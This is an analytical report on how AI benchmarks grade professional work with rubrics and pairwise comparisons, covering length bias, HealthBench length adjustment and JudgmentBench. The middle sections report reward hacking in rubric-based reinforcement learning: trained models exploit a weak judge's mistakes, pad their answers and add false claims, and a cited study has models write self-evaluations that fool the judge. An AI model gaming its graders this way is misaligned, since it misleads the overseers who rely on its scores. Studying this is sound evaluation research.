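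Removing tasks that models can already do keeps a benchmark's average scores down. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch has partly automated that step. This is sensible for a test of what AI can't yet do, but a model's average can fall just as the model becomes more useful. If a model scored 100% on one task and 60% on each of nine others, removing the solved task would lower its average from 64% to 60%.

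### Totals from different rubrics

A rubric's author can raise every model's score by adding easy criteria, without any model improving. Suppose a memo meets 6 of 10 equally weighted criteria and scores 0.60. If the author adds ten easy criteria, such as "mentions New Hampshire" and "refers to the video", and the memo meets them all, it now meets 16 of 20 and scores 0.80. Two groups of experts who write rubrics separately will unintentionally differ in how easy their criteria are, because no standard sets how demanding the average criterion should be.

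PRBench's top scores were 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law, but this doesn't show that models are equally good at both. The lawyers may have written harder questions or stricter criteria. The choice of tasks matters just as much. PRBench's hard sets contain the half of the tasks on which the 20 models scored lowest on average. The best scores on these sets drop to 0.39 and 0.37, with the same rules and LLM judge.

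Other benchmarks differ even in what they count. The company Artificial Analysis runs AA-Briefcase, which gives models long projects built from thousands of emails, chat threads and other files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of criteria but met all of them on only 3% of tasks. The table shows how little these headline numbers have in common:

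| Benchmark | Best score reported | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| PRBench, all legal tasks | 0.50 | Points earned, minus penalties, out of the positive points |
| PRBench, hard legal tasks | 0.37 | The same, on the half of the tasks where models did worst |
| Epoch's October test | 65% | Share of the rubric items that an employee's work should meet |
| AA-Briefcase | 3% | Share of tasks on which the model met every criterion |
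| Remote Labor Index | 15.8% | Share of projects at least as good as a paid professional's |

The last two rows are both for Claude Fable 5, but they don't show that it is five times as good at freelance projects as at office work.

Comparisons between models are much more reliable when the tasks, criteria, judge and settings are the same. Comparing scores across benchmarks requires models that have been tested on several of them. Epoch's Capabilities Index uses these models' scores to estimate how hard each benchmark is. If the same models score 80% on one test and 40% on another, the index treats the second as harder and counts success on it as better evidence of ability. Rubric benchmarks could be linked in the same way, but the result would again be a relative scale, and a law firm would still need lawyers to decide what score makes a memo fit to send.

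## Long answers and training towards the criteria

A model can raise its rubric score by writing more, because most criteria check that the answer includes something, and few check that it leaves something out.

### What an extra paragraph is worth

The invented wiretapping rubric has 26 positive points and one fault worth −8. A memo that explains the right to record police and recommends dismissal earns 18 points, for a score of 0.69. Adding a paragraph about the missing warrant would raise the score to 23/26, or 0.88. Adding three more pages on the history of wiretapping law would meet no criterion and trigger no fault, so the score would stay at 0.88, but the lawyer would have to read them.

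A model usually doesn't know what the rubric contains, so each extra paragraph is a bet:

expected gain = (chance of meeting a new criterion × its points) − (chance of triggering a fault × its penalty)

Suppose a speculative paragraph has a 20% chance of earning 5 points and a 5% chance of losing 8. The expected gain from adding it is 1.0 − 0.4, or 0.6 points, and it stays positive as long as the chance of losing the 8 points is below 12.5%. On PRBench's sample finance rubric, the paragraph can't lower the score, because none of the 17 criteria is negative.

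Experts can write a criterion that penalises a specific tangent. Akyürek and colleagues give the example of one that deducts points for discussing Section 355 of the US tax code when it is irrelevant. But the expert has to predict the tangent, and no one would list every irrelevant section of the tax code.

A voter who simply likes long text would also reward the three pages of history, or the same argument made twice, whereas text earns credit under a rubric only if it meets a criterion. But a busy lawyer can vote against a memo for being too long, while a grader using a rubric can penalise length only if the rubric has a criterion for it.

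Akyürek and colleagues plotted each model's PRBench score against its average answer length, counting only letters and digits because most answers contain formatting symbols. On the finance tasks, Kimi K2 Thinking scored about as well as Grok 4 Fast Reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but with much shorter answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the longest answers, nearly twice as long as the best ones.

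Length therefore doesn't guarantee a high score, but the plot can't show how much it helps, because the models also differ in ability. Kimi might have scored higher with longer answers, and Claude might have scored lower with shorter ones. Measuring the effect requires comparing longer and shorter answers from the same model.

### Scores adjusted for length

OpenAI has done this for HealthBench and for HealthBench Professional, a newer set of 525 tasks from clinicians. It ran several of its models at different verbosity settings and fitted a straight line to the results, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on the August versions of those models. The adjustment is:

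adjusted score = score − penalty × (characters − 2,000) / 500

On a scale from 0 to 100, the penalty is 2.99 points for HealthBench, 3.92 for its hardest tasks and 1.47 for HealthBench Professional. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points. The table shows the HealthBench results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026):

| Model | Average characters | Unadjusted score | Adjusted score |
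|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2,285 | 58.7 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,930 | 55.4 | 55.8 |

With the adjustment, GPT-5.1 drops from first place to last, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship, rises from seventh to a tie for second. Without it, OpenAI's models would seem to have become worse at health questions since GPT-5. On HealthBench Professional, the adjustment lowers every score by 3.6 to 8.4 points but doesn't change the order of the eight models, because the penalty is smaller and the models' scores are further apart.

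The adjustment is crude. It penalizes a useful paragraph as much as filler of the same length, and a blank answer would gain 12 points on HealthBench if nothing limited the formula. OpenAI also derived the penalty from its own models, and other companies' models may gain more or less from longer answers. Still, OpenAI publishes the unadjusted scores and the lengths, so readers can see the adjustment's effect. Another group's health benchmark, *InclusionMed* (2026), has adopted the adjusted score for HealthBench Professional.

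### Turning verdicts into a reward

Length matters more when developers train models on rubric scores. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. This method works well for mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. According to *MetaRubric* (2026), *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025) extended this method to open-ended tasks by using criteria specific to each request.

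Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether higher rewards of this kind bring better answers. Each round of their training has four steps:

1. The model receives a request, without the rubric, and writes 16 answers.
2. An LLM judge marks every criterion for each answer.
3. A formula adds the weights of the merits present and the faults avoided, then divides by the total of all the weights. (This equals the min-normalised score.)
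4. The training algorithm makes answers with an above-average reward more likely and the others less likely.

The model never sees the criteria, but over thousands of requests it learns what kind of text earns points. If longer answers tend to meet more criteria, it learns to write longer answers, whether or not the extra text helps a reader.

### Higher rewards and worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and science questions. They trained it twice in each field, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then checked the judges' verdicts.

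For every 25 rounds of training, the team looked at the criteria for which the model had just started to get credit. They calculated the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric:

| Field and training judge | New credit the panel rejected | Growth in answer length | Change in overall quality |
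|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | 39%, rising to 65% | 4.1 times | −2.26 |
| Science, weak judge | 63%, rising to 75% | 2.4 times | −1.65 |
| Medicine, stronger judge | 15–21%, no upward trend | 2.8 times | −0.95 |
| Science, stronger judge | 19–28%, no upward trend | 1.6 times | −0.31 |

With the weak judge, the model increasingly learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Two larger versions of Qwen, trained on the medical questions, showed the same pattern. The team sorted 53,447 of the mistakes into three kinds. In 36% of cases, the judge passed a criterion with several parts after finding only some of them. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer merely implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea, or just the right topic, instead of the exact claim. PRBench's rule that criteria should be atomic would help with the first kind. Both judges made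 the three kinds in similar proportions, but the weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes.

A model can also learn to address the judge directly. Mahmoud and colleagues cite a 2025 project by He and colleagues in which models wrote long evaluations of their own work that fooled the judge.

A stronger judge fixes only part of the problem. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of requests when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of requests. On the 7-point scale, the trained model's answers had improved by 1.07 points in completeness but fallen by 0.85 in factual correctness, 1.10 in relevance and 2.91 in conciseness.

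Adding a paragraph to an answer probably gains more points than it loses. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the weight in a sample of their rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something, while only 8.6% depended on checking that claims were true or that something was absent. During training, the share of "contains something" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of criteria it met that checked for truth or absence fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers also made more false claims, as one would expect if a model adds content and few criteria check whether it is true.

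HealthBench provided a more independent check, since physicians wrote its rubrics and the model did not train on them. With the weak judge, the model's score rose from about 0.23 to 0.29 and then fell to 0.28, even though the training reward was still rising. With the stronger judge, it reached 0.32 and stayed there.

This gain may come from length, because longer answers also score higher on HealthBench. If the answers started at 1,000 characters and grew to 2.8 times that length, OpenAI's penalty for the extra 1,800 characters would be about 11 points out of 100, more than the gain of 8 or 9. The penalty may be too high for such a small model, so this doesn't prove that length caused the gain. Still, a second rubric benchmark is poor evidence that training on the first one worked, unless its scores are adjusted for length.

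These experiments probably overstate the danger for expert rubrics like PRBench's. An automated system generated the training rubrics, and none of their criteria had a negative weight. On HealthBench, criteria that check for truth or absence carry 22.5% of the weight. The instructions for judging without a rubric also favoured the original model, because they emphasised factual errors and told the panel to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. No doctors compared the two models' answers, and the team did only one training run per setting. Still, the fall in conciseness and relevance is large, and all three panel members agreed on the direction of the changes.

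*Cura 1T* (2026) reports a training change that raised average scores but sharply lowered scores on some tasks. The developers found that their base model lost HealthBench points mostly by leaving out required content, so they trained it on examples that included such content. Its score rose from 0.503 to 0.601 on HealthBench Professional and from 0.222 to 0.332 on the hardest HealthBench tasks. But on a subset of tasks the scores fell by 0.252 and 0.508, and the developers undid the change. A second attempt, with less training and no boilerplate in the examples, reached 0.634 and 0.372. These numbers come from the benchmark that guided the training, so they don't show whether clinicians would prefer the new answers.

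Researchers are now trying to make such training harder to exploit. *MetaRubric* revises and reweights the criteria during training in response to the model's mistakes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tests for exploitation every 20 steps. Both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the model's answers to unfamiliar tasks. If the training judge's scores are much higher, the model has probably learned to exploit that judge.

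### What publishing the criteria changes

PRBench's main tasks and their criteria are public, so other researchers can run the benchmark and find faults in its rubrics, but developers can also train on the tasks and criteria. Akyürek and colleagues present the criteria as a resource for research on reward modelling, the design of rewards used in training. A model trained on these criteria could score well on PRBench without being much better at law.

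The experiments with Qwen suggest that knowing the criteria can raise a model's score considerably. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the medical rubrics in the untrained model's instructions, the panel gave its answers an average of 0.75. Without the rubrics, the same model scored 0.30 at most, and training on rubric rewards never brought it close to 0.75. The model gained at least 0.45 from being told what the graders wanted, without learning any more medicine. Memorising a public rubric could have a similar effect.

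Developers can also adapt a system to public tasks without training a model. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, built a medical system from existing Gemini models and repeatedly tested it on HealthBench Professional. They identified the specialties with the most room for improvement and added separate specialist knowledge for three of them (gastroenterology, ophthalmology and neurology). The final version scored 0.627 on all 525 tasks, compared with 0.590 for OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians and 0.437 for answers written by physicians. The changes may well help with new cases, but scores on the tasks that guided them can't show this.

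Length may explain most of the lead that Cruz and Rey-Blanco's system has over ChatGPT for Clinicians, 0.627 to 0.590. The 0.481 they quote for GPT-5.4 is adjusted for length, but the formula they give for scoring their own system has no length adjustment. If the ChatGPT for Clinicians score is adjusted and theirs isn't, the length penalty would take about 3 points off their score for answers of 3,000 characters, the top of their usual target range. Their lead is 3.7 points, which they already describe as within the statistical error.

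Both PRBench and ProfBench keep some tasks private to detect this kind of problem. Akyürek and colleagues have a private set for monitoring whether future models have seen the public tasks, and Wang and colleagues hold back half of ProfBench. If a model has memorised the public tasks, it should do better on them than on the private ones. The private tasks may simply be harder, so the gap has to be compared with the gap for models that came out before the benchmark. The scores in this example are invented:

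| | Public tasks | Private tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older models, on average | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| New model | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.11 |

The gap between public and private scores is 0.09 larger for the new model than for the older ones, so about 0.09 of its public score may come from having seen the tasks. The new model still made a real improvement of 0.05 on the private tasks. But half of ProfBench is only 40 tasks. If the new model's lead over the older ones typically varied by 0.15 from task to task, the 95% margin of error on the 0.09 would be about 0.07, so a set this small can detect only a large effect.

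Testing on private tasks also can't reveal whether a model has learned to exploit rubrics in general. A habit of writing long answers that mention everything would earn extra points on private rubrics too, if those rubrics had the same mix of criteria. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training reward also rose on test questions the model had not trained on, while the quality of its answers fell. To detect this, someone has to compare whole answers without the rubric, and for legal memos that person should be a lawyer.

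## Rubrics and pairwise judgments tested on the same work

JudgmentBench, which Yang and colleagues released in May 2026, contains judgments from 51 practising lawyers who assessed the same legal work with both rubrics and pairwise comparisons. The comparisons recovered the answers' intended order of quality far better than the rubric scores did, and took less than half the time. But the intended order came from instructions to a language model, so the result depends on whether those instructions produced differences in legal quality.

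### Thirty tasks at three levels

The 30 tasks come from BigLaw Bench, a benchmark by the legal AI company Harvey that mirrors the work large law firms bill for. Fourteen concern litigation and 16 concern transactions. One task is to write an indemnification clause that favours the client more, and another is to list questions for potential jurors. Harvey also supplied the rubrics, which have between 2 and 26 criteria and average 13.

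Claude Opus 4.6 wrote every answer. Its prompt specified a quality level for each of six dimensions: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance. Yang and colleagues set all six to the same level, either "excellent", "good" or "intermediate", and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. They generated 50 answers for each task and level so that no result depended on one unusually good or bad answer.

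Eleven of the lawyers work at two large US firms, and the other 40 came through the data company Snorkel AI. Their median experience was 10 years. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in three pairs, with no ties allowed. The lawyers alternated between the two methods from task to task and could skip tasks outside their field. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise judgments, with about 17 lawyers per task for each method.

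### Two measures, two very different gaps

The win rate, which measures single judgments, is the share of pairs in which a lawyer preferred the answer from the higher level or, when using the rubric, gave it the higher score. A tied rubric score counts as half a win, and guessing would give a win rate of 0.5.

To calculate the rank correlation, Yang and colleagues pooled the judgments for each task. They averaged the rubric scores at each level and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the comparisons, so each method gave one ranking of the three levels. The ranking's correlation with the intended order is 1 if the two match, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped, and −1 if the order is reversed. The result is the average over the 30 tasks.

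| | Comparisons | Rubrics | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation | 0.908 | 0.150 | 0.758 (0.494 to 1.021) |
| Win rate | 0.669 | 0.542 | 0.127 (0.067 to 0.186) |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | about 4.7 minutes | |

Both rows describe the same judgments, and most of the difference between them comes from pooling. Rubrics look almost useless in the first row, while the second shows a moderate advantage for comparisons.

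Suppose 17 lawyers vote independently on a pair, and each has a 66.9% chance of picking the higher-level answer. The majority will pick it 93% of the time. If each lawyer's chance is 54.2%, the majority will pick it only 64% of the time. Pooling has turned a gap of 13 percentage points into one of 29. The rank correlation then doubles the gap, because its scale runs from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1. With three levels, the average correlation is roughly twice the share of correctly ordered pairs, minus one:

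| Lawyers pooled | Correlation at 66.9% accuracy | Correlation at 54.2% accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| 17 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| 101 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The same two levels of accuracy can therefore produce a gap of 0.25 or 0.58, depending on how many lawyers take part. With enough independent lawyers, both columns would reach 1 and the gap would disappear.

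The real gap of 0.758 is even larger because the pooled rubric scores did worse than this calculation predicts, putting only 53% to 60% of the pairs of levels in the intended order. With 30 tasks, that could be chance. But Yang and colleagues point out that rubric errors need not be independent. If a rubric leaves something out, every lawyer who uses it leaves it out too, so adding lawyers doesn't correct the error.

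The rank correlation is the right figure for a benchmark with 17 lawyers per task. The win rate is more useful to a law firm that asks one partner to choose between two drafts, and the firm can expect that partner to agree with the intended order about two times in three. When two lawyers compared the same two levels of the same task, usually with different sample answers, they favoured the same level only 55.3% of the time.

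### Was "excellent" work better work?

Yang and colleagues checked the quality levels in two ways. A lawyer with more than 30 years of experience reviewed several ways to vary the quality of answers, and judged that prompting gave a realistic picture of how associates' work varies. GPT-5.4 then compared pairs of answers, and chose "excellent" over "good" 69 times out of 100 and "good" over "intermediate" 67 times. This second check also compared whole answers, so it is not surprising that lawyers' later comparisons produced the same order.

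Length may be a more serious problem, since the prompt asked for more completeness and depth at the higher levels, which usually takes more words. Yang and colleagues could partly predict the lawyers' choices from surface features such as word count, sentence length and number of headings. The predictions scored 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the predictions used all the features together, they don't show how much of the comparisons' advantage came from length.

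A hypothetical example shows how much length could matter. Suppose the higher-level answer is longer in 90% of pairs, and wins 70% of the time when it is longer and 42% when it is shorter. Its overall win rate is then 67.2%, close to the real one. If being longer helps an answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, the higher-level answer would win 56% of the time at equal length, halfway between 42% and 70%. Length would then account for 11.2 of the 17.2 points above chance. The other 6 points would be only slightly more than the 4.2 points by which the real rubric scores beat chance. The split would be different if lawyers rewarded long answers but didn't penalize short ones.

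Even then, the lawyers might not have been fooled, because a memo that covers more law has to be longer. Still, a lawyer who compares two legal documents in under two minutes can tell which is longer much more easily than which contains the correct reading of a contract.

The results by experience also raise doubts about the levels:

| Years of practice | Lawyers | Win rate, comparisons | Win rate, rubrics |
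|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 3 | 0.746 | 0.649 |
| 4–7 | 14 | 0.743 | 0.555 |
| 8–11 | 15 | 0.675 | 0.555 |
| 12–15 | 7 | 0.686 | 0.514 |
| 16–19 | 3 | 0.637 | 0.550 |
| 20 or more | 7 | 0.557 | 0.506 |

The most senior lawyers barely preferred the "excellent" answers, whichever method they used. If "excellent" meant better legal work, they should have recognised it most often. Some of the groups of lawyers are tiny, and senior lawyers may have less patience with long answers. But this result is hard to reconcile with the theory that comparisons do well because they draw on experienced lawyers' unspoken knowledge. Yang and colleagues offer that theory and a simpler one, that choosing between two answers takes less mental effort than scoring one.

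The study also used eight LLM judges. Of the five in this table, four told the levels apart better than the lawyers did when they compared answers, but all five did worse than the lawyers with rubrics:

| Judge | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.599 | 0.427 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.702 | 0.449 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.890 | 0.465 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.852 | 0.446 |
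| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.820 | 0.533 |

All eight LLM judges did better with comparisons than with rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 picked the higher-level answer 89% of the time, so the three levels differ in some consistent way. Since some models picked the higher-level answer much more reliably than lawyers did, that difference may have more to do with how the answers are written than with the law in them.

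### Did the rubrics cover what changed?

A rubric can only separate two answers if they differ on its criteria. Yang and colleagues compared lawyers' scores on single criteria that award points, across answers from different levels. About three quarters of these comparisons were ties:

| Levels compared | Higher level got more points | Tie | Higher level got fewer points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and good | 13.3% | 75.7% | 11.1% |
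| Good and intermediate | 13.1% | 75.2% | 11.7% |
| Excellent and intermediate | 14.1% | 75.4% | 10.5% |

On a rubric with 13 such criteria, an excellent and an intermediate answer would tie on about ten. The excellent answer would score higher on about 1.8 of the rest and lower on about 1.4. A margin that small is easy to reverse, especially since lawyers who scored the same answer agreed only moderately (a reliability of 0.442, from 206 overlapping scores).

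A likely explanation for the ties is that all three answers to a task had similar content, since the same model wrote them from the same passages of the reference documents. A thoughtful discussion of a change-of-control clause and a shallow one would both meet a criterion such as "identifies the change-of-control clause". The lawyers' scores were spread over the whole range, so the ties were not due to answers getting full marks on everything. The rubrics were also relevant to the six dimensions, as 67 of the 84 criteria in five sampled rubrics concerned one of them, mostly completeness.

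Penalties explain some of the LLM judge's poor results with rubrics. GPT-5.4 gave the intermediate, good and excellent answers averages of 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 points for their merits, which is the intended order. It then deducted 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0 points for faults, which left the excellent answers with the lowest total. Ignoring the deductions raised the share of tasks on which excellent answers beat intermediate ones from 37% to 83%. With the lawyers' scores, the same change raised it only from 57% to 63%.

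BigLaw Bench can deduct points for each occurrence of a fault, so a longer answer has more chances to lose points. GPT-5.4 may have been too strict, but if its judgments were correct, the answers labelled "excellent" contained more mistakes and ranking them lower was correct.

### A defence of rubrics

In *SoK*, an October review of how people and models grade legal answers, Nagl (2026) calls pairwise comparison the strongest challenge to rubrics for ranking answers. Nagl still recommends rubrics and has two objections to the experiment. First, its prompts moved all six dimensions up or down together, whereas real answers differ in which issues they address, and rubrics capture those differences. Second, nobody had checked Harvey's rubrics against graded answers before using them.

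A test in the November version of JudgmentBench bears on the first objection. Yang and colleagues generated answers with mixed settings, such as excellent precision with intermediate nuance, and had GPT-5.4 judge 1,500 pairs. Comparisons had a win rate of 0.58 and rubrics 0.45. This gap of 0.13 did not differ significantly from the gap for pairs of original answers one level apart, so moving all the dimensions together does not seem to explain why rubrics lost, at least with this judge.

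The test does not address the rest of the objection. A memo with excellent precision and intermediate nuance may discuss the same issues as one with intermediate precision and excellent nuance. In the wiretapping case, one lawyer might build the memo on the right to record police and another on the missing warrant, but no setting in the experiment is designed to produce that kind of difference.

Nagl also argues that preferences can't serve as exam grades. German law entitles candidates to the essential reasons for their grade, which a bare preference doesn't give, and a script's rank depends on which other scripts it is compared with. These are good reasons to grade exams with rubrics, but they don't show that rubric scores rank answers better. Nagl develops rubric judges and says this may bias the review.

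In one study in the review, however, detailed criteria did not stop an LLM judge from missing what human examiners thought decisive. Polish researchers gave the judge the official criteria and the correct legal analysis for an exam that qualifies people to hear public-procurement appeals. It gave three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examination committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors.

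### Law exams, where comparing added nothing

Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Machines*, tested LLM grading on final exams from highly ranked US law schools. The exams covered civil procedure, contracts, torts and corporations, according to University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* GPT-5 graded 205 students' scripts. Nagl reports that its grades correlated with the professors' grades at 0.66 to 0.80 when it had little guidance, and at 0.78 to 0.93 with the professor's rubric. GPT-5 did no better when it compared scripts in pairs, with the rubric in view, than when it graded each script alone.

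This seems to contradict JudgmentBench, but the two studies differ in almost every respect:

| | JudgmentBench | US law exams |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | One model's, at three prompted levels | Students' |
| Judges | Lawyers and LLMs | GPT-5 |
| Rubric available during comparisons | No | Yes |
| Standard | The intended order | The professor's grade |
| Better method | Comparisons | Neither |

The third row suggests that JudgmentBench's comparisons may have done better because the judges were free to look beyond the rubric, an advantage that giving GPT-5 the rubric would remove. If the reason were that comparing is easier than scoring, the advantage should have remained, though what is easier for tired lawyers may not be easier for a model.

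It also matters whose grades serve as the standard. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the study's authors, told Artificial Lawyer that law professors had written both the exams and the rubrics (*AI Can Grade Law School Exams About As Well As Professors*, 2025). A rubric should predict its own author's grades well, whether or not those grades are right. Eric Posner, another author, says there is no objective grade, and probably a range of reasonable grades for every exam. According to the University of Chicago Law School, detailed rubrics bring the model closer to one professor's approach but leave less room for judgment when a student writes something unexpected.

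JudgmentBench's standard may have favored pairwise judgments, because GPT-5.4 checked its order by comparing whole answers. The exam study may have favored rubrics, because its standard came from the people who wrote them.

### Tests outside law

In Benton and Gallacher's GCSE study, real comparisons had no advantage over marks turned into winners and losers. JudgmentBench's win rate relies on a similar conversion, but comparisons still came out ahead there. Pupils' essays vary naturally, and the GCSE researchers judged both methods by how well they predicted the pupils' other English results, a standard that neither method had defined. But an examiner who gives an essay one overall mark isn't scoring it against a list of criteria like Harvey's. The GCSE result therefore suggests that comparing is no better than marking, but it is little evidence of whether whole judgments are better than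 criteria.

However, Nagl cites a 2025 study by Shibata and Miyamura in which LLM judges did better when they ranked essays through pairwise comparisons than when they scored them one at a time.

*From Relevance to Utility* (2026) reports a larger test of how the team behind Yuanbao, a Chinese AI search service, scores sets of search results. People compared 2,000 pairs of sets and chose the better one in each. When a model scored each set without a rubric, the higher score matched the human choice 68.7% of the time. With a rubric, it matched 79.3% of the time. Agreement fell by 6.5 points when the negative criteria were left out, by 5.0 when the fine-grained criteria were merged, and by only 0.3 when every criterion had the same weight.

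So rubric scores can follow people's overall preferences fairly well. Matching preferences was easier with this rubric than with Harvey's, because the people making the comparisons had instructions to consider specific things, such as how recent and authoritative the results were, and a rubric writer would know to score those things. The experiment also didn't have the model compare two sets directly, so it can't show whether direct comparisons would have matched people's preferences more closely.

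Yang and colleagues acknowledge that other rubrics might have done better on their legal tasks. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) gives some reason to think so. Its researchers built rubrics for long research questions by pooling the content of several reports. Five experts then compared these with rubrics written by people and by a language model, judging how well each covered the important content and how usable it was. The pooled rubrics won 70% of their comparisons, the model's 40% and the human-written ones 28%. An expert writing alone seems to forget things that a set of answers would have brought to mind. However, the experts judged the rubrics, not the scores they produce, and the study covered only 25 questions.

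### An experiment that would separate the explanations

JudgmentBench changed two things at once. Its lawyers either judged parts on an absolute scale or wholes on a relative one, so the result can't show which difference mattered. A better experiment would use all four combinations:

- scoring a memo with a rubric
- giving the whole memo one mark out of 100
- choosing the better of two whole memos
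- choosing the better of two memos on each criterion

The memos should come from several lawyers and several models, so that they cover different issues. The organisers would then damage some of the memos in known ways, to create a ranking that doesn't depend on any grading method. Each damaged version would have one change: an important argument replaced with harmless text of the same length, a misstatement of what a court decided, three pages repeating earlier points, or the main advice moved to the end. Few lawyers would dispute that each change makes a memo worse.

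The organisers would pair the damaged version of one memo with the intact version of another, then swap which of the two is damaged for other lawyers. The difference between the two results would measure the effect of the damage. A lawyer should never see a memo beside its own damaged version, because the altered passage would stand out and pairwise judgments would outperform the rubrics too easily. Different lawyers, who don't know about the changes, would write the rubrics.

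The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Comparing is easier than scoring | Both kinds of comparison notice more of the damage than both kinds of scoring |
| Criteria miss qualities of the whole | Both whole-memo methods do better, above all when the main advice comes last |
| Comparisons reward length | Lawyers who compare whole memos prefer the ones with three repetitive pages |
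| Harvey's rubrics didn't cover what the prompts changed | Rubrics notice missing arguments and misstated cases about as well as comparisons do |

More than one of these could be true. Repeating the two comparison methods with GPT-5, with and without the rubric, would also show whether the rubric caused comparing to lose its advantage on the law exams.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point difference in accuracy between two methods, a study needs about 1,430 judgments per method if accuracy is around 65%. JudgmentBench collected close to that number for each of its two methods. Four methods would need about 5,700 judgments, or roughly 460 hours of lawyers' time at JudgmentBench's average pace. The actual requirement would be somewhat higher because judgments by the same lawyer are not independent.

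## Benchmarks that use both methods

Several benchmarks already combine expert criteria with comparisons, but at different stages: when people judge the work, when a formula merges the scores, when researchers select test examples, or when a model writes new criteria.

### GDPval: comparing models with professionals

For OpenAI's GDPval, professionals in 44 occupations wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request and a professional's finished product, which takes about seven hours to make on average. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 220 of these tasks.

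A grader from the same occupation sees the request, any reference files and the unlabelled deliverables, then ranks the deliverables. Each model made three deliverables per task, and three graders compared each one with the professional's. This required 1,980 comparisons per model, each taking more than an hour. According to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), the graders used detailed rubrics to make their choices, but only their overall verdicts count toward the score.

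GDPval uses real experts as judges, which Arena Expert's prompt filter can't guarantee. Like the Remote Labor Index, it has a fixed human standard. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first round, with 47.6% of its deliverables rated as good as the professional's or better. This is further from parity than it looks, because ties count in the model's favour. If a model were exactly as good as the professionals and 10% of comparisons ended in ties, it would score 55%.

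Graders also gave written reasons for their votes. Claude did especially well on layout, and GPT-5 on following instructions and calculating correctly. When OpenAI told GPT-5 to check its files for formatting errors and cut needless words, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points, although the instructions contained no professional knowledge. Presentation evidently affects experts' votes too, even when they spend an hour on each one.

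The graders agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, with half credit when only one of them called a tie. This figure is hard to interpret because it isn't corrected for chance agreement, which depends on how often a model wins. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons. Ignoring ties, two graders who gave random verdicts at that rate would agree 78% of the time, compared with 50% for a model that won half its comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement for the weakest models, so the average probably overstates agreement about the best ones.

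OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the professionals 65.7% of the time, and less often when it judged strong OpenAI models. Hiding the models' names didn't always conceal their identities, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

The choice of tasks adds noise that more graders can't remove. If a model's true win rate typically varied by 35 percentage points from task to task, the 95% margin of error on 220 tasks would be about 5 points. Each task also has only one human deliverable, so an unusually good or bad one affects every model's score.

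### When losing work is still usable

OpenAI had other experts review the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the professional's. Their most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". In about 23% of ratings, the expert thought the model's work was better, and about 29% were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were catastrophic. If everything that won or tied was usable, at most about 18% of GPT-5's deliverables were unfit for use (29% of the 61% that did not win).

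This second question makes a large difference to how useful GPT-5 seems. Professionals took 404 minutes per task on average and 109 minutes to review a model's work, while GPT-5 needed under five minutes to produce it. OpenAI's estimate assumes that a professional redoes the task whenever the model's work fails to win:

expected time = model time + review time + (1 − win rate) × professional's time

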